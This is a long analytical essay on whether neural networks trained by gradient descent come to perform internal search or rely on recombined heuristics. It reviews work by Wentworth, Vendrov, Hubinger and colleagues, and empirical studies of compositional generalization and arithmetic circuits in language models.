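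Sometimes one of the parts is new, such as an eleventh value of an attribute or a twenty-first attribute that turns out to matter, and the library has nothing stored for it. Block discusses a similar case, in which the judge asks his machine about the latest events in the Middle East but the programmers finished their list last year. He replies that a system can be intelligent and know nothing about current events, and that the programmers could choose to imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. That seems fair, and it applies to systems that search as well. A planner can compare plans only if it can roughly predict what each would lead to, and it can't learn how an unfamiliar device behaves by comparing more of them. It has to experiment, ask someone or reason from something similar. Wentworth lists information-gathering as a separate part of problem-solving for much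 the same reason. Handling new parts therefore requires learning at run time at least as much as search, although it is probably the ability that impresses people most.

Finally, the goal can be new while everything else stays the same. A stored list of turns is useless when someone moves the exit of the maze, and the rule about rain is wrong once getting wet no longer matters. A system that keeps a map, or knows what rain does to books and clothes, can use the same knowledge for the new goal. Of the four cases, this one gives search the clearest advantage over stored responses, because a stored response doesn't involve evaluating outcomes against a goal. The odd jobs on Wentworth's list were mostly new in the second and fourth ways. Shipping books abroad by Christmas, for example, involved a new goal and a new combination of tasks, but parcels, addresses and deadlines were familiar.

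Ruthenis tries to show, with his argument from fatal failure, that selection favours systems that can handle the harder cases. In his comment on Wentworth's post, he adds that the pressure is even stronger when selection favours systems that can thrive in whole environments unlike any they have met. He suspects that human intelligence arose this way.

The argument gives a reason to value generality, but it doesn't show that generality has to come from search. An animal that flees from anything unfamiliar protects itself in many situations it can't assess. Fleeing doesn't solve the problems those situations pose, but that doesn't matter if the animal only needs to survive. Trained networks are also under different pressure from animals. Ruthenis sees a similarity in current training, because developers mostly don't repeat examples, so each one is new to the network. But a fresh example from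 the same sources is usually new only in the first or second sense. And if a network fails on something stranger after release, the failure doesn't change the network unless its developers train it again.

### Whether people succeed by searching

People are the best evidence that something can handle all four kinds of novelty, so it matters how they do it. A reader of *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* told Vendrov that searching for ways to meet an objective seemed central to human abilities. The reader thought anyone who denied this should describe an algorithm that is nearly as capable as a person but does no search.

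Vendrov disagreed that search explains what sets people apart from other species. He preferred the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that people are successful because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate across great distances and many generations. On this view, individuals aren't especially good at thinking, optimizing or searching. He also gave the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. He said it is superhuman in a very complex domain and very probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts.

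The reader replied that search could be useful to people whether or not it distinguished them from other animals, and that nobody doubted the importance of culture. But the reader argued that a bundle of heuristics couldn't build a printing press or a steam engine unless it first acquired the right heuristics through long evolutionary trial and error, whereas people built steam engines without generations of selection for better engineers. The reader also thought that AlphaZero's policy network was perhaps the clearest case of search in any system then existing, and Vendrov came to think that the two of them were using different definitions.

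Culture explains very well why so many people can do things that few of them could have worked out themselves. A child who learns a method for addition can add any list of numbers without searching, because somebody else devised the method. The standard way of multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes about a million single-digit multiplications. Levesque notes that a much faster procedure, which appeared in 1962, needs on the order of 57,000. People who have used it since did not have to discover it. If most of what looks like individual problem-solving is running inherited procedures, then human versatility is much weaker evidence for internal search than it seems.

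But the hypothesis doesn't explain where the procedures come from. Somebody had to find the faster multiplication, and the first steam engine couldn't have been a copy of an earlier one. Individuals may search when they invent things. Or many people may each try a small variation on what they already know, while others copy the variations that work. This is also a search, since it produces candidates and keeps the good ones, but it happens across a population, and no one person needs to do much of it. The steam engine is evidence that the process is far quicker than genetic evolution, but it doesn't show how much of the process went on in any one person's mind. Neither Vendrov nor the reader offered measurements that would settle this, and Vendrov said he wasn't sure what the hypothesis implied for AI.

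### The same explosion in search

The counting argument meant to rule out stored responses also applies to search. A planner who must make 20 choices with 10 options each has 10^20 possible plans, as many as there were situations in the earlier example. Trying them one by one would be no more feasible than memorizing an answer for every situation.

Combinatorial explosion of this kind is a reason to doubt that the mind is domain-general, applying the same methods to every kind of problem. Without specialized guidance, such a mind would have too many alternatives to consider. The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue in *Origins of domain specificity* that human performance depends on machinery specialized for particular kinds of problem. Arguments for this view and for general-purpose search can both start from combinatorial explosion, though they reach nearly opposite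 conclusions. The explosion is also a problem for Cosmides and Tooby's view, because people learn many tasks their ancestors never faced, and no fixed set of specialized mechanisms could have covered them all.

Block cites the AI researchers Newell and Simon, who thought that an intelligent system's job is to keep its search from growing exponentially. He asks whether the system must avoid such growth altogether or only postpone it until the problem is solved. If it must avoid the growth altogether, people may not count as intelligent, since they may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a cleverly compressed table of responses might also count as intelligent. The choice between stored responses and search therefore depends on which can postpone exponential growth for longer on the problems that actually come up.

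Wentworth answers that search can generate its own guidance. His best-understood example is problem relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints. The maze path-finder did this when it ignored the walls and steered by straight-line distance.

The distance guide can greatly reduce the number of cells a solver has to search. Suppose the exit is 40 steps due east of the start in a large grid, the solver moves one cell at a time, and no walls are in the way. A path-finder that spreads out evenly in all directions marks more than 3,000 cells before it reaches the exit, while one that follows the guide can go straight there through about 40. Walls make the guide less reliable, and following it will take the solver into dead ends that point towards the exit. But the solver calculates the guide from the problem itself, so it doesn't need training on this particular maze. Wentworth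 takes the existence of methods like this as proof that a general process can produce heuristics for problems that are new to it.

His second reason is that many heuristics still work when the goal changes, as the habit of fixing the time slot first does. Wentworth offers two explanations. The first is that problems in the same environment share constraints, such as the laws of physics, human laws, limited money and travel speed, and the same few constraints tend to be the bottlenecks in very different projects. The second is that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a small amount of summary information, while noise wipes out the rest, so getting the summary right is useful for many purposes. For example, someone waiting for a guest needs to know when the guest will arrive, but hardly ever which streets they took.

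This supports the case for search, but it also supports the sceptics. If heuristics depend mainly on the environment, a library of responses learned thoroughly in one environment may already cover many unseen goals, where search seemed to have its clearest advantage. The sceptics' argument is weaker when the environment is new or its constraints vary from problem to problem.

Interactions between features affect search and stored responses in the same way. If the planner's 20 choices don't affect one another, it can settle each separately and consider only 200 options in all, just as 200 stored numbers covered all the situations. If every choice affects every other with no pattern, the planner's problem is like the lock with 20 dials, and neither search nor stored responses will work.

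The two approaches perform differently when the features that interact change from one problem to the next. A square grid of 10 by 10 cells has 180 places where an internal wall could stand, which allows more than 10^54 layouts. Each wall directly separates only two cells, but which cells end up connected depends on the whole layout. A library would need either responses prepared for all of these layouts or a rule, such as following the left wall, that suits every maze of a given type, whereas a path-finder works from the layout it is given. Scheduling, travel and repairs are often like this, because each case has its own obstacles. Premise 2 looks strongest for such problems, where a solver that can break up a problem it has not seen before has an advantage.

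Relaxation still depends on choosing the right constraint to ignore. Leon Lang objected that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction unless the solver already has some natural way of dividing problems up. In the maze, ignoring the walls gives the solver a useful guide. If it instead keeps the walls and ignores the rule that each move covers only one cell, it could cross any open corridor in a single move, so the guide would hardly distinguish a short corridor from a long one. The solver has to know that the first simplification is better, and that knowledge may itself be a learned heuristic, or come from trying several simplifications and comparing the results. Nathan Helm-Burger, another reader of the post, suggested testing an agent's generality by checking whether it can produce new heuristics suited to the task at hand, rather than reusing the few it has already found, and thought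 somebody should work out what such a test would look like.

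## How far heuristics can be recombined

According to Premise 2, heuristics give good answers only near the cases they were tuned on in training. The strongest reply is that each heuristic depends on only a few features of a situation, so heuristics can handle a situation that is new as a whole if the features each one uses are familiar. Someone who has never arranged a wedding on a boat may have learned on separate occasions that caterers want a headcount, that guests can't leave a boat early and that wheelchairs need ramps. All three rules apply to the wedding, and a plan that follows all three is new.

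The wedding is easy to plan because the rules don't conflict. If the only boat with a ramp were too small for all the guests, someone would have to notice and resolve the conflict, and the three rules don't cover how to do that. So the strength of the reply depends on how heuristics combine.

### The heuristics hypothesis

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a post on LessWrong, extends the reply to everything neural networks do. Its author defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from training data, such as a logical AND, an arithmetic operation or the retrieval of one fact. Each layer of a network contains many heuristics, and later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones. On this account, networks generalize by combining learned heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The author guesses that a network may use between a thousand and a million heuristics to process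 each input, and thinks larger networks are more capable mostly because they have learned more heuristics and more ways to compose them. In a November 2024 edit, the author predicted that all deep networks will still be "heuristics based" ten years later, however powerful they become.

The hypothesis's author allows that language models may search or plan, and claims only that heuristics would do the searching. This is possible because the post uses "heuristic" more broadly than Premise 2 does. Enough ANDs, ORs and additions, arranged in layers, can compute which of two candidates scores higher, so a network made only of the post's heuristics could be comparing alternatives.

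The author considers this breadth the theory's biggest weakness. Anything can be broken down into simple functions if the bag has no size limit, so some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable. The author thinks the claim that people will be able to understand the pieces is easier to test. The author also points out that researchers can find simple heuristics more easily than complicated structures, so the evidence so far probably favours the hypothesis more than it should.

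The hypothesis is a rival to search only if it limits how heuristics combine. The limit might be that their outputs only add up, or that they interact in a few fixed ways. The hypothesis would then predict which new combinations a network gets right, and experiments could test those predictions.

### Inside and outside the training data

"Near the cases" is a spatial metaphor, as is the common criticism that neural networks can interpolate between their training examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, examined this criticism using a geometric definition. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains all of them and has no dents. For nails in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new example counts as interpolation if it falls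 inside the hull of the training examples and as extrapolation if it falls outside. An image can be a point if each pixel's brightness is one coordinate, so a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions.

With so many dimensions, almost nothing counts as interpolation. By a 1988 theorem, if points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the training set's convex hull unless the set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. That is about 51 points in 20 dimensions and 11 trillion in 100, though the theorem is exact only in the limit of many dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because most of a region's volume in high dimensions lies close to its boundary. The outermost 5 per cent of a disc's radius holds about 10 per cent of its area, but in a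 100-dimensional ball the same shell holds more than 99 per cent of the volume.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network's internal representation of photographs, which has 512 coordinates. With 10 coordinates picked at random, 90 per cent of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 it was 26 per cent, and with 30 it was 1 per cent. They concluded that current networks almost always extrapolate, and that extrapolation is not a sign of failure, since these networks perform well.

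If Balestriero and colleagues are right, the claim that networks only interpolate is false under the standard definition, which counts a point as interpolation only if it lies within the convex hull of the training data. But this definition is a poor guide to recombination. Balestriero and colleagues give the example of a many-dimensional cube, where each corner lies outside the convex hull of the others. A situation described by 30 yes-or-no features is such a corner, so every new combination of familiar features counts as extrapolation, even one that a library of heuristics could handle by adding up one stored number per feature.

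Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the point about high dimensions but rejected the conclusion. He trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits or sort small photographs into ten categories, then compressed the activity of each network's last hidden layer, which had 128 units. Four to eight numbers were enough to reconstruct the activity without reducing the network's accuracy. In this compressed space, the vast majority of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, and the more accurate networks needed fewer numbers. Both findings can be true, roughly as a village can lie between two towns along a winding road and still be far from the straight line between them on the map.

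Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that it makes no difference whether the data vary along only a few dimensions, because the hull depends on the whole flat space that the data curve through. They also showed that common methods of reducing data to two dimensions do not preserve which points are inside the hull. So the two sides disagree mainly about which space matters, and less about the facts.

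Bonnasse-Gahot also found that the hull isn't a very good predictor of accuracy. Closeness to training images predicted it better, and the difference was larger in the better networks. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that test images fall outside the hull even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but only to an extent that it calls "significant yet limited". So "interpolating" can still usefully mean doing well on new cases whose learned features are close to those of the training cases. Premise 2 is plausible in that sense, but it is weaker than it sounds, because situations that look very different can have similar learned features. A network with good features can therefore do well on cases that look very unlike its training cases. Evidence from small image classifiers can't show how unlike they could be for tasks such as planning a wedding.

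### Why combinations of skills can improve with scale

Even if a library of heuristics could in principle handle combinations absent from the training data, training still has to produce one that does. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) give a mathematical reason to expect that it will as language models grow. They assume that understanding a piece of text takes several skills. For example, to work out who "they" are in "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader needs grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations. If there are 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four, far too many for all of them to occur in the training data.

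The argument relies on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a language model's size, the amount of its training data and its error in predicting the next word. Part of this error is unavoidable because a writer can often choose among several next words. The rest, called the excess, roughly halves when both the model and its training data are ten times larger. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's mistakes on simple comprehension questions rise and fall with this excess.

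Suppose that 1,000 texts each need eight skills picked at random from a set of 100, so that each skill occurs in about 80 texts. If the model fails on 100 of the texts, the failures might include every text that needs one particular skill. Each failed text also needs seven or eight other skills, but these are spread across the remaining 99. For each of those skills, only about seven of the 80 texts that need it are failures.

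The failures could instead moderately impair a larger group of skills. Arora and Goyal prove a limit on this impairment that holds however the failures are distributed. For a very large collection of texts with the same proportions, their basic bound implies that, for at least 80 per cent of skills, the model fails on no more than about 31 per cent of the skill's texts. The bound is loose, and they expect real models to do better.

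The argument extends to combinations of skills. Suppose a model fails on 20 per cent of texts, and a model ten times larger, with ten times more data, fails on 10 per cent. If we join the texts at random in twos, the larger model fails on a joined text when it fails on either half, so it fails on at most 20 per cent of them. Each joined text needs 16 random skills, which we can treat as eight random pairs. The bound depends only on the failure rate and the number of random items per text, so it guarantees the larger model the same competence on pairs of skills as the smaller model has on single skills. Another tenfold increase in size and data gives the same guarantee for sets of four.

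The theory explains why a model can't do well on new text while failing on most new combinations of skills. Nearly every new text involves a set of skills that didn't occur together in training, so such a model would make many more errors than the scaling laws predict. But the theory starts from the fact that models do well on new text, which already implies part of its conclusion.

The guarantee also depends on skills mixing at random. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as finance or science, but within each cluster any skill can appear with any other. Real texts hardly ever combine maritime law with ballet, and the theory doesn't guarantee competence on such rare combinations. Arora and Goyal say that their measure of competence doesn't capture generalization to a different distribution of texts. It also doesn't cover sets of skills larger than those a single text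 requires. The proof doesn't depend on how a model combines its skills, which they attribute only to "some internal combinational process", so it is equally compatible with a library and with search.

### Which combinations training needs

Experiments can control which combinations a network sees. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built families of artificial tasks from a fixed set of modules, each a grid of random numbers. For each task, they multiplied a few modules by strengths between 0.5 and 1 and added them together. The sum became the settings of a small network, whose outputs were the correct answers. A second network received an input and a description of the task, and had to produce the same answer. This was a multilayer perceptron, a plain type of network with no special machinery for combining parts.

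Six modules can be chosen from 32 in 906,192 ways. Redhardt and colleagues withheld most of the tasks from training, up to 99.9 per cent in some runs, and tested the network on those. When they enlarged the family of tasks but withheld the same share, the network did better on the withheld tasks. The number of training tasks it needed also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks did better too, even though they had more capacity to memorize the training tasks.

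Redhardt and colleagues explain this by comparing the sizes of the general solution and the memorized one. They prove that a multilayer perceptron can approximate every task in such a family using a number of units that grows only linearly with the number of modules. Memorizing every task would take exponentially more units. The general solution is therefore much smaller for large families, and they cite earlier evidence that training tends to produce simple solutions. But they haven't proved that training must produce the general one.

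The same results held for a family of tasks in which an agent moves around a grid and the modules are rewards for different things. The network had to choose the best moves for combinations of rewards, including combinations that never occurred in training. A plain network learned to act well on new goals built from familiar ones, even though new goals in a familiar setting had looked like the best case for search. The study wasn't designed to show whether the network planned internally.

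Success depended on which combinations training included:

- If a module never appeared in training, the network generally failed on tasks that used it.
- If a few modules appeared only rarely, performance dropped noticeably. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can simply memorize the few tasks that contain a rare module. A few especially common modules did no harm.
- If the modules fell into two groups that never mixed in training, the network did badly on tasks that mixed them, although it had practised every module.

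The third result reflects a limit of the training data, not just a weakness of this network. Redhardt and colleagues prove that when groups never mix, different sets of modules can produce the same training data but require different answers on the mixed tasks. So no learner, including one that searches, could work out the right answers from the training data alone.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested something similar with images. They trained networks to name two attributes of a pictured object, such as its colour and shape, then tested them on pairs of values that had never occurred together in training. With four colours, four shapes and two training combinations for each value, a network sees eight of the 16 pairs, which makes 768 training images if every pair appears in 8 positions and 12 rotations. Performance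 on the missing pairs improved when the training data included more values and more combinations, but not when it only included more images of the same pairs. These findings agree with those of Redhardt and colleagues, although the two papers' titles seem to conflict, because a larger number of different combinations helped in both studies.

Uselis and colleagues found that with enough variety, the networks represented an object as the sum of a part for its colour and a part for its shape. A network that does this can compute the representation of a blue circle from objects it has already seen, by adding the representations of a red circle and a blue square and subtracting that of a red square. They prove that, with such representations, two combinations per value are enough to get every other combination right. For 100 colours and 100 shapes, that means 200 pairs out of 10,000. Existing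 large vision models, such as CLIP and DINO, did better than chance on unseen pairs but were far from perfect, which suggests that they have this structure only in part. One reason may be that many plausible pairs, such as "tiny seat", hardly ever occur in ordinary image collections.

The simplest form of recombination is adding up separate parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, point out that a model that only adds one value for each component generalizes perfectly when the task is additive but can't learn some other tasks at all, such as judging whether two things are the same. Suppose the total must be positive for red–red and blue–blue and negative for red–blue and blue–red. The two matching pairs together contain each colour once in first place and once in second place, and so do the two mismatched pairs. Both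 groups therefore have the same combined total, which can't be both positive and negative.

Networks with hidden layers don't have this limit, because with enough units they can learn any training data. But that doesn't guarantee the right answers on combinations left out of training. Redhardt and colleagues also chose tasks that share a lot of structure. Their definition excludes families in which each combination has its own unrelated answer, as with the 20-dial lock. Their experiments therefore show that recombination can work very well when a short rule covers all the combinations and training samples them widely. They say that for real-world data, where nobody knows the underlying process, it is still an open question which training data would be enough.

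### Arithmetic from partial rules

Arithmetic has a short rule for all combinations, as the pamphlet-sized Book B shows, so it is a good test of whether a network finds the short rule or builds a library. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) traced which parts of several language models produce the answers to simple arithmetic problems by analysing how each part affects the result. A few components move the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. Neurons in the later layers then raise the scores of possible answers, each following its own rule about the numbers.

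For example, when the language model Llama 3 8B works out 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the difference is between 150 and 180, and another because it ends in 8. These two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, so other neurons have to make 158 the most likely answer. One of them responds when the second number leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 after division by 50, as 68 does. Together the rules give the right answer, though none of them performs subtraction.

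According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, the models use a bag of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorization, and these heuristics are already the main source of correct answers early in training. This is good evidence that recombining heuristics works. A rule about differences between 150 and 180 applies to many pairs of numbers, as does a rule about last digits, so together they can cover pairs that never appeared in training.

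In the mechanism that Nikankin and colleagues describe, the rules raise the score of 158 because of features of the question, which makes them heuristics in the sense of Premise 2. The mechanism superficially resembles search, because every possible answer gets a score and the model favours the highest. But a search would also check candidates, for instance by adding 68 to 158 to see whether the result is 226, and nothing in the mechanism does this.

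*The Heuristics Hypothesis* calls it surprising that models with up to 70 billion parameters solve arithmetic with heuristics, since arithmetic seemed the most algorithmic task there is. It accepts the objection that a model might eventually learn a proper algorithm with enough training, but replies that AI could transform the world well before then.

The form of the rules in the study suggests that this particular library may generalize well to new pairs of numbers of familiar size but badly to much longer ones. A rule about the range from 150 to 180 doesn't apply to differences in the billions, so the model needs more rules to cover larger numbers, whereas Book B handles longer numbers by repeating the same few steps. Testing this inference would take experiments on longer numbers.

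### Longer chains and missing parts

The experiments with modules tested new combinations of about the same size as those in training. Longer combinations are a different problem, partly because small errors add up. If a network gets each part right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets a combination of 3 parts right 94 per cent of the time, one of 30 parts 55 per cent and one of 100 parts 13 per cent. Its failures on long combinations could look like an inability to recombine skills, when they come from applying slightly unreliable skills many times.

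The second is that some combinations are deep, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps in one pass. Adding heuristics helps only if some of them do several steps at once, and those work only for the particular sequences of steps they fit. A system that can run the same step repeatedly, or write down intermediate results and read them back, avoids this limit.

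Researchers have reported both kinds of result for language models. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes how Qiu and colleagues (2022) tested whether larger models were better at turning new combinations of phrases into formal commands. When the researchers trained the models further on the task, larger size either made no difference or hurt performance. When they only put examples in the model's input, larger models did better, but smaller models with the further training still beat them. *Faith and Fate*, by Dziri and colleagues (2023), became a standard reference for the limits of these models on problems with many steps. Redhardt and colleagues cite it among nine studies in which models have a gap in compositional generalization that often doesn't close with scale.

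These older failures don't contradict the later successes of Redhardt and colleagues. Their networks were trained on clean artificial tasks that covered every module well, while language models learn from text in which some skills are rare and others hardly ever occur together. Redhardt and colleagues also cite several studies in which transformers, the type of network behind language models, recombined parts in controlled settings. But the studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of each failure came from gaps in the training data, small errors adding up, or depth.

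Image generators show a similar mixture. Redhardt and colleagues gave four of them prompts such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. The generators tended to succeed on the types of prompt for which a simple probe could read the separate ingredients from their internal activity. How well the probe could do this accounted for 49 to 76 per cent of the variation in success, depending on the generator. This correlation doesn't show that the readable ingredients caused the success. Redhardt and colleagues also note earlier findings that generators do worse as prompts combine more concepts.

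A network can fail even on short combinations if it lacks a necessary part. The plainest case is the missing module in the artificial tasks, but a library may instead contain parts that predict well and are the wrong ones for a new question. Kepler's laws describe the shape and timing of orbits without reference to force, and astronomers could use them to predict the positions of planets. Newton's law of gravitation covers the same orbits, and also tides, falling stones and the pull of one planet on another. No combination of Kepler's laws would let someone calculate a tide. Similarly, a network might predict orbits accurately without having learned anything it could apply to other questions about gravity, so accurate predictions of orbits alone wouldn't show which kind of knowledge it had.

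### What search could add

None of these studies tested whether adding search to a failing network would make it succeed, though supporters of internal search may see the failures as evidence for it. There is little reason to expect search to fix several of them. Comparing more candidates doesn't supply a module that training left out, and it can't determine which answer is right when the training data fit several. Longer sums require repeating a few steps many times without error, which Book B does without search.

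Search can help more when the solver doesn't know which parts to combine. In most of these experiments, the task description specifies the parts the network needs, as in a request for a panda in a Hawaiian shirt. But someone with a broken boiler, a small budget and guests arriving on Friday has to work out which of their skills are relevant and in what order to use them. Choosing three parts from 16 gives 560 possible selections, and many more if the order matters. An obvious way to choose is to try several and keep the best.

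But one of Redhardt and colleagues' experiments suggests that a network can sometimes identify the right parts without being told. The network received no description of the task, only some example inputs with their correct answers, and had to infer which of the 16 modules produced them. A simple probe failed completely to read the selection from the examples, but the same kind of probe could read most of it from the network's internal activity. On new tasks, the network accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the correct answers. Nobody checked how it did this. It may have weighed many selections at once in its layers, or it may have learned a direct route from examples to modules. Such a route would be a heuristic for choosing heuristics, and if such rules generalize widely, they would do much of what supporters of Premise 3 and Premise 4 attribute to search.

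The strongest evidence that recombination needs search would come from an experiment that varies only the search. Researchers could test two versions of one trained library on the same unfamiliar problems, one that answers directly and one that compares several candidate combinations first. Both versions would need to do the same amount of computation, because otherwise any advantage of the second version might come from the extra steps rather than from comparing candidates.

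## Whether training puts the search inside the network

Premise 3 is that a system must work out its answer to a new problem at run time. How much it has to work out depends on what training has already prepared. A network with thousands of well-tuned rules may need to do little more than apply the relevant ones, while a network with few rules has to do most of the narrowing down of possible answers at run time. Hubinger and colleagues compared what these two arrangements require in a small mathematical model.

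### A budget of bits

Their model has N kinds of situation, and success in each takes a completely distinct policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The network can do x bits of narrowing itself each time it runs, but training must spend f(x) bits to find a network capable of this. The rest of the budget goes into tuning the policies, and because no two situations share a policy, each gets only an Nth of it. The network's own x bits need no such division, since it can apply all of them to the situation in front of it. So each situation receives

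(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that makes this total as large as possible.

The formula was published without numbers, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose P is 1,000,000 and f(x) is 100x². Training then uses 10,000 bits to find a network that does 10 bits of its own narrowing, and 40,000 to find one that does 20. Raising x is worthwhile as long as each extra bit takes fewer than N bits of training, which is true up to x = N/200. It also can't go above 100, because f(100) uses all of P.

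| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits the network does itself (x) | Bits of tuning per situation | Total | Total without run-time work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 1,000 kinds of situation, the network's own optimization adds almost nothing. With 100,000, tuning alone would give each situation only 10 bits, and the best use of the whole training budget is to produce a network that does its own optimization. Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in evolution. Evolution tunes plants' behaviour directly across a huge range of situations, so it has to stay simple. Animals with nervous systems can behave in more complicated ways because they do some of the optimization themselves as situations arise.

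In this model, more training doesn't by itself make heuristics the better choice. P sets the cap but doesn't appear in x = N/200. If P rises to 100 million, the cap rises to 1,000, but with 100,000 kinds of situation the best x is still 500.

The formula leaves out the amount of computation available at run time. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that limited computation puts some maximum on x. If that maximum were 20 bits, each of the 100,000 situations would get 29.6 bits in total instead of 100. Comparing candidates one by one would take about 10^15 comparisons to supply the 50 bits in the middle row. A network could narrow the candidates that much only by ruling out many at once, so the model supports search in the broad sense better than in the narrow one.

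### How many kinds of situation there are

The model depends on N, which is hard to count, and Hubinger and colleagues call their own definition of it somewhat vague. One environment might always have the same broad features but random details, while another has two very different categories with little variation within each, and it isn't clear which has the larger N. They suggest imagining that the variety changes at one level of detail and stays constant at the others.

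The assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy is a bigger problem, because it rules out recombination. Suppose instead that the situations are built from 1,000 reusable parts, and that tuning a part helps equally in every situation that contains it. Training is then split among 1,000 parts, so N becomes 1,000 in the tuning term. With the same P and f as before, the best x is 5 whether there are ten thousand situations or ten trillion, and each situation gets 1,002.5 bits.

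This second calculation is also only an illustration, and it favours heuristics by assuming that the parts need no extra tuning to work together. If every pair of parts needed its own tuning, training would have to tune 499,500 pairs, and x would return to its cap of 100. The model's result therefore depends on how many pieces training has to tune separately, which depends on how strongly the features of a situation interact. Redhardt and colleagues built their artificial tasks from a few shared modules, which resembles the case with 1,000 parts.

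A task can also have no reusable parts. A reader of the forum version of Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' paper proposed a game of this kind. In the one-player version, the player starts with a random string and adds either "A" or "B" to the end, ten times. After each addition, the computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a code that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The player wins if the first binary digit of the final hash is 1. About half of all sequences win, and nothing about the starting string reveals which. A player who can compute the hash can test sequences before playing, and finds a winning one in two attempts on average. A player who relies on patterns from earlier games wins about half the time.

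The reader offered this as a counterexample to another reader's claim that heuristics alone are enough for any level of performance. The second reader accepted it but said the claim was about "realistic" tasks, which they admitted they didn't know how to define. Real tasks presumably lie between the hash game and the 1,000 reusable parts.

The model's assumption that the cost f(x) doesn't depend on N is also disputed. The paper's reason for it is that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in every environment. A reader called this "blatantly false" for anything short of an idealized optimizer, because a practical one needs built-in knowledge of its domain. Some problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have a particular structure, but only for a solver designed to use that structure. One of the paper's authors agreed that the cost varies with the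 environment but expected most of the variation to be in how much optimization a situation needs. The reader strongly expected the opposite.

The difference could reverse the conclusion. If f(x) were N × x²/10, it would be the same as before at N = 1,000 but would grow in proportion to N. The best x would then be 5 for any N up to 400,000, so more variety would not push training toward a better optimizer.

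The formula also counts a bit of run-time work as much as a bit of tuning. The same reader objected that search generalizes well only when the system knows which options it has, what each leads to and how good the results are. AlphaZero could simulate its games exactly because their rules were built in. Programs for StarCraft and Dota have no such simulator, and their developers left most of the optimization to training instead of using AlphaZero's method. If a planner's predictions are wrong, its 20 bits of narrowing lead to a plan that is good only according to those predictions.

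### Search as a compressed policy

Hubinger and colleagues give a second reason to expect search, which requires less variety. Training tends to favour simpler networks, and a search procedure can be a very short way to specify a complicated policy. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but one strategy, a tree search guided by heuristics, plays well in all of them. Kees and colleagues compare a book of memorized openings with a much shorter program that works out the same moves by looking ahead. Search can't shorten the policy when there is no structure to exploit, as with a classifier trained on random noise.

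Hubinger and colleagues argue that the saving could appear even if training used a single maze, provided the maze was long enough. As a rough illustration, suppose every junction has two exits, so a stored route takes one bit per junction, and a path-finding program takes 4,000 bits. The stored route is shorter for a maze of 200 junctions. The program is shorter if the maze has more than 4,000 junctions, or if training includes more than 20 mazes of 200 junctions each. But in mazes that can be solved by following the left wall, that rule is shorter than either. A preference for short programs leads to search only when no shorter rule solves the task.

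Wentworth argues that training would favor compact policies, which depend on only a few of a network's parameters. The other parameters can take any value without changing the policy, so many different settings of the network produce it and training is more likely to reach one of them. If each parameter had ten possible values, a policy that fixed five parameters would correspond to 1,000 times as many networks as one that fixed eight. Since the network also needs to handle varied problems, Wentworth expects it to contain a few general components instead of many specialized ones.

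Vendrov replies to this argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, pointing out that description length doesn't measure how long a program takes to run. His extreme example is a sorting method that shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but a list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so sorting it at a billion shuffles per second would take about 77 years on average. Programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, and Vendrov thinks this has given people a mistaken idea of what training finds.

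The amount of computation a network can use is fixed before training. Vendrov describes a typical case as at most 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training then looks for the parameters that give the best approximate solution within those limits. Any search has to share the computation with everything else the network does. If evaluating one plan well took a tenth of the 5 billion operations, the network could compare at most ten plans, which provides little more than three bits of selection, and would have no operations left to generate good ones. Using the same operations for a better direct policy might well improve performance more.

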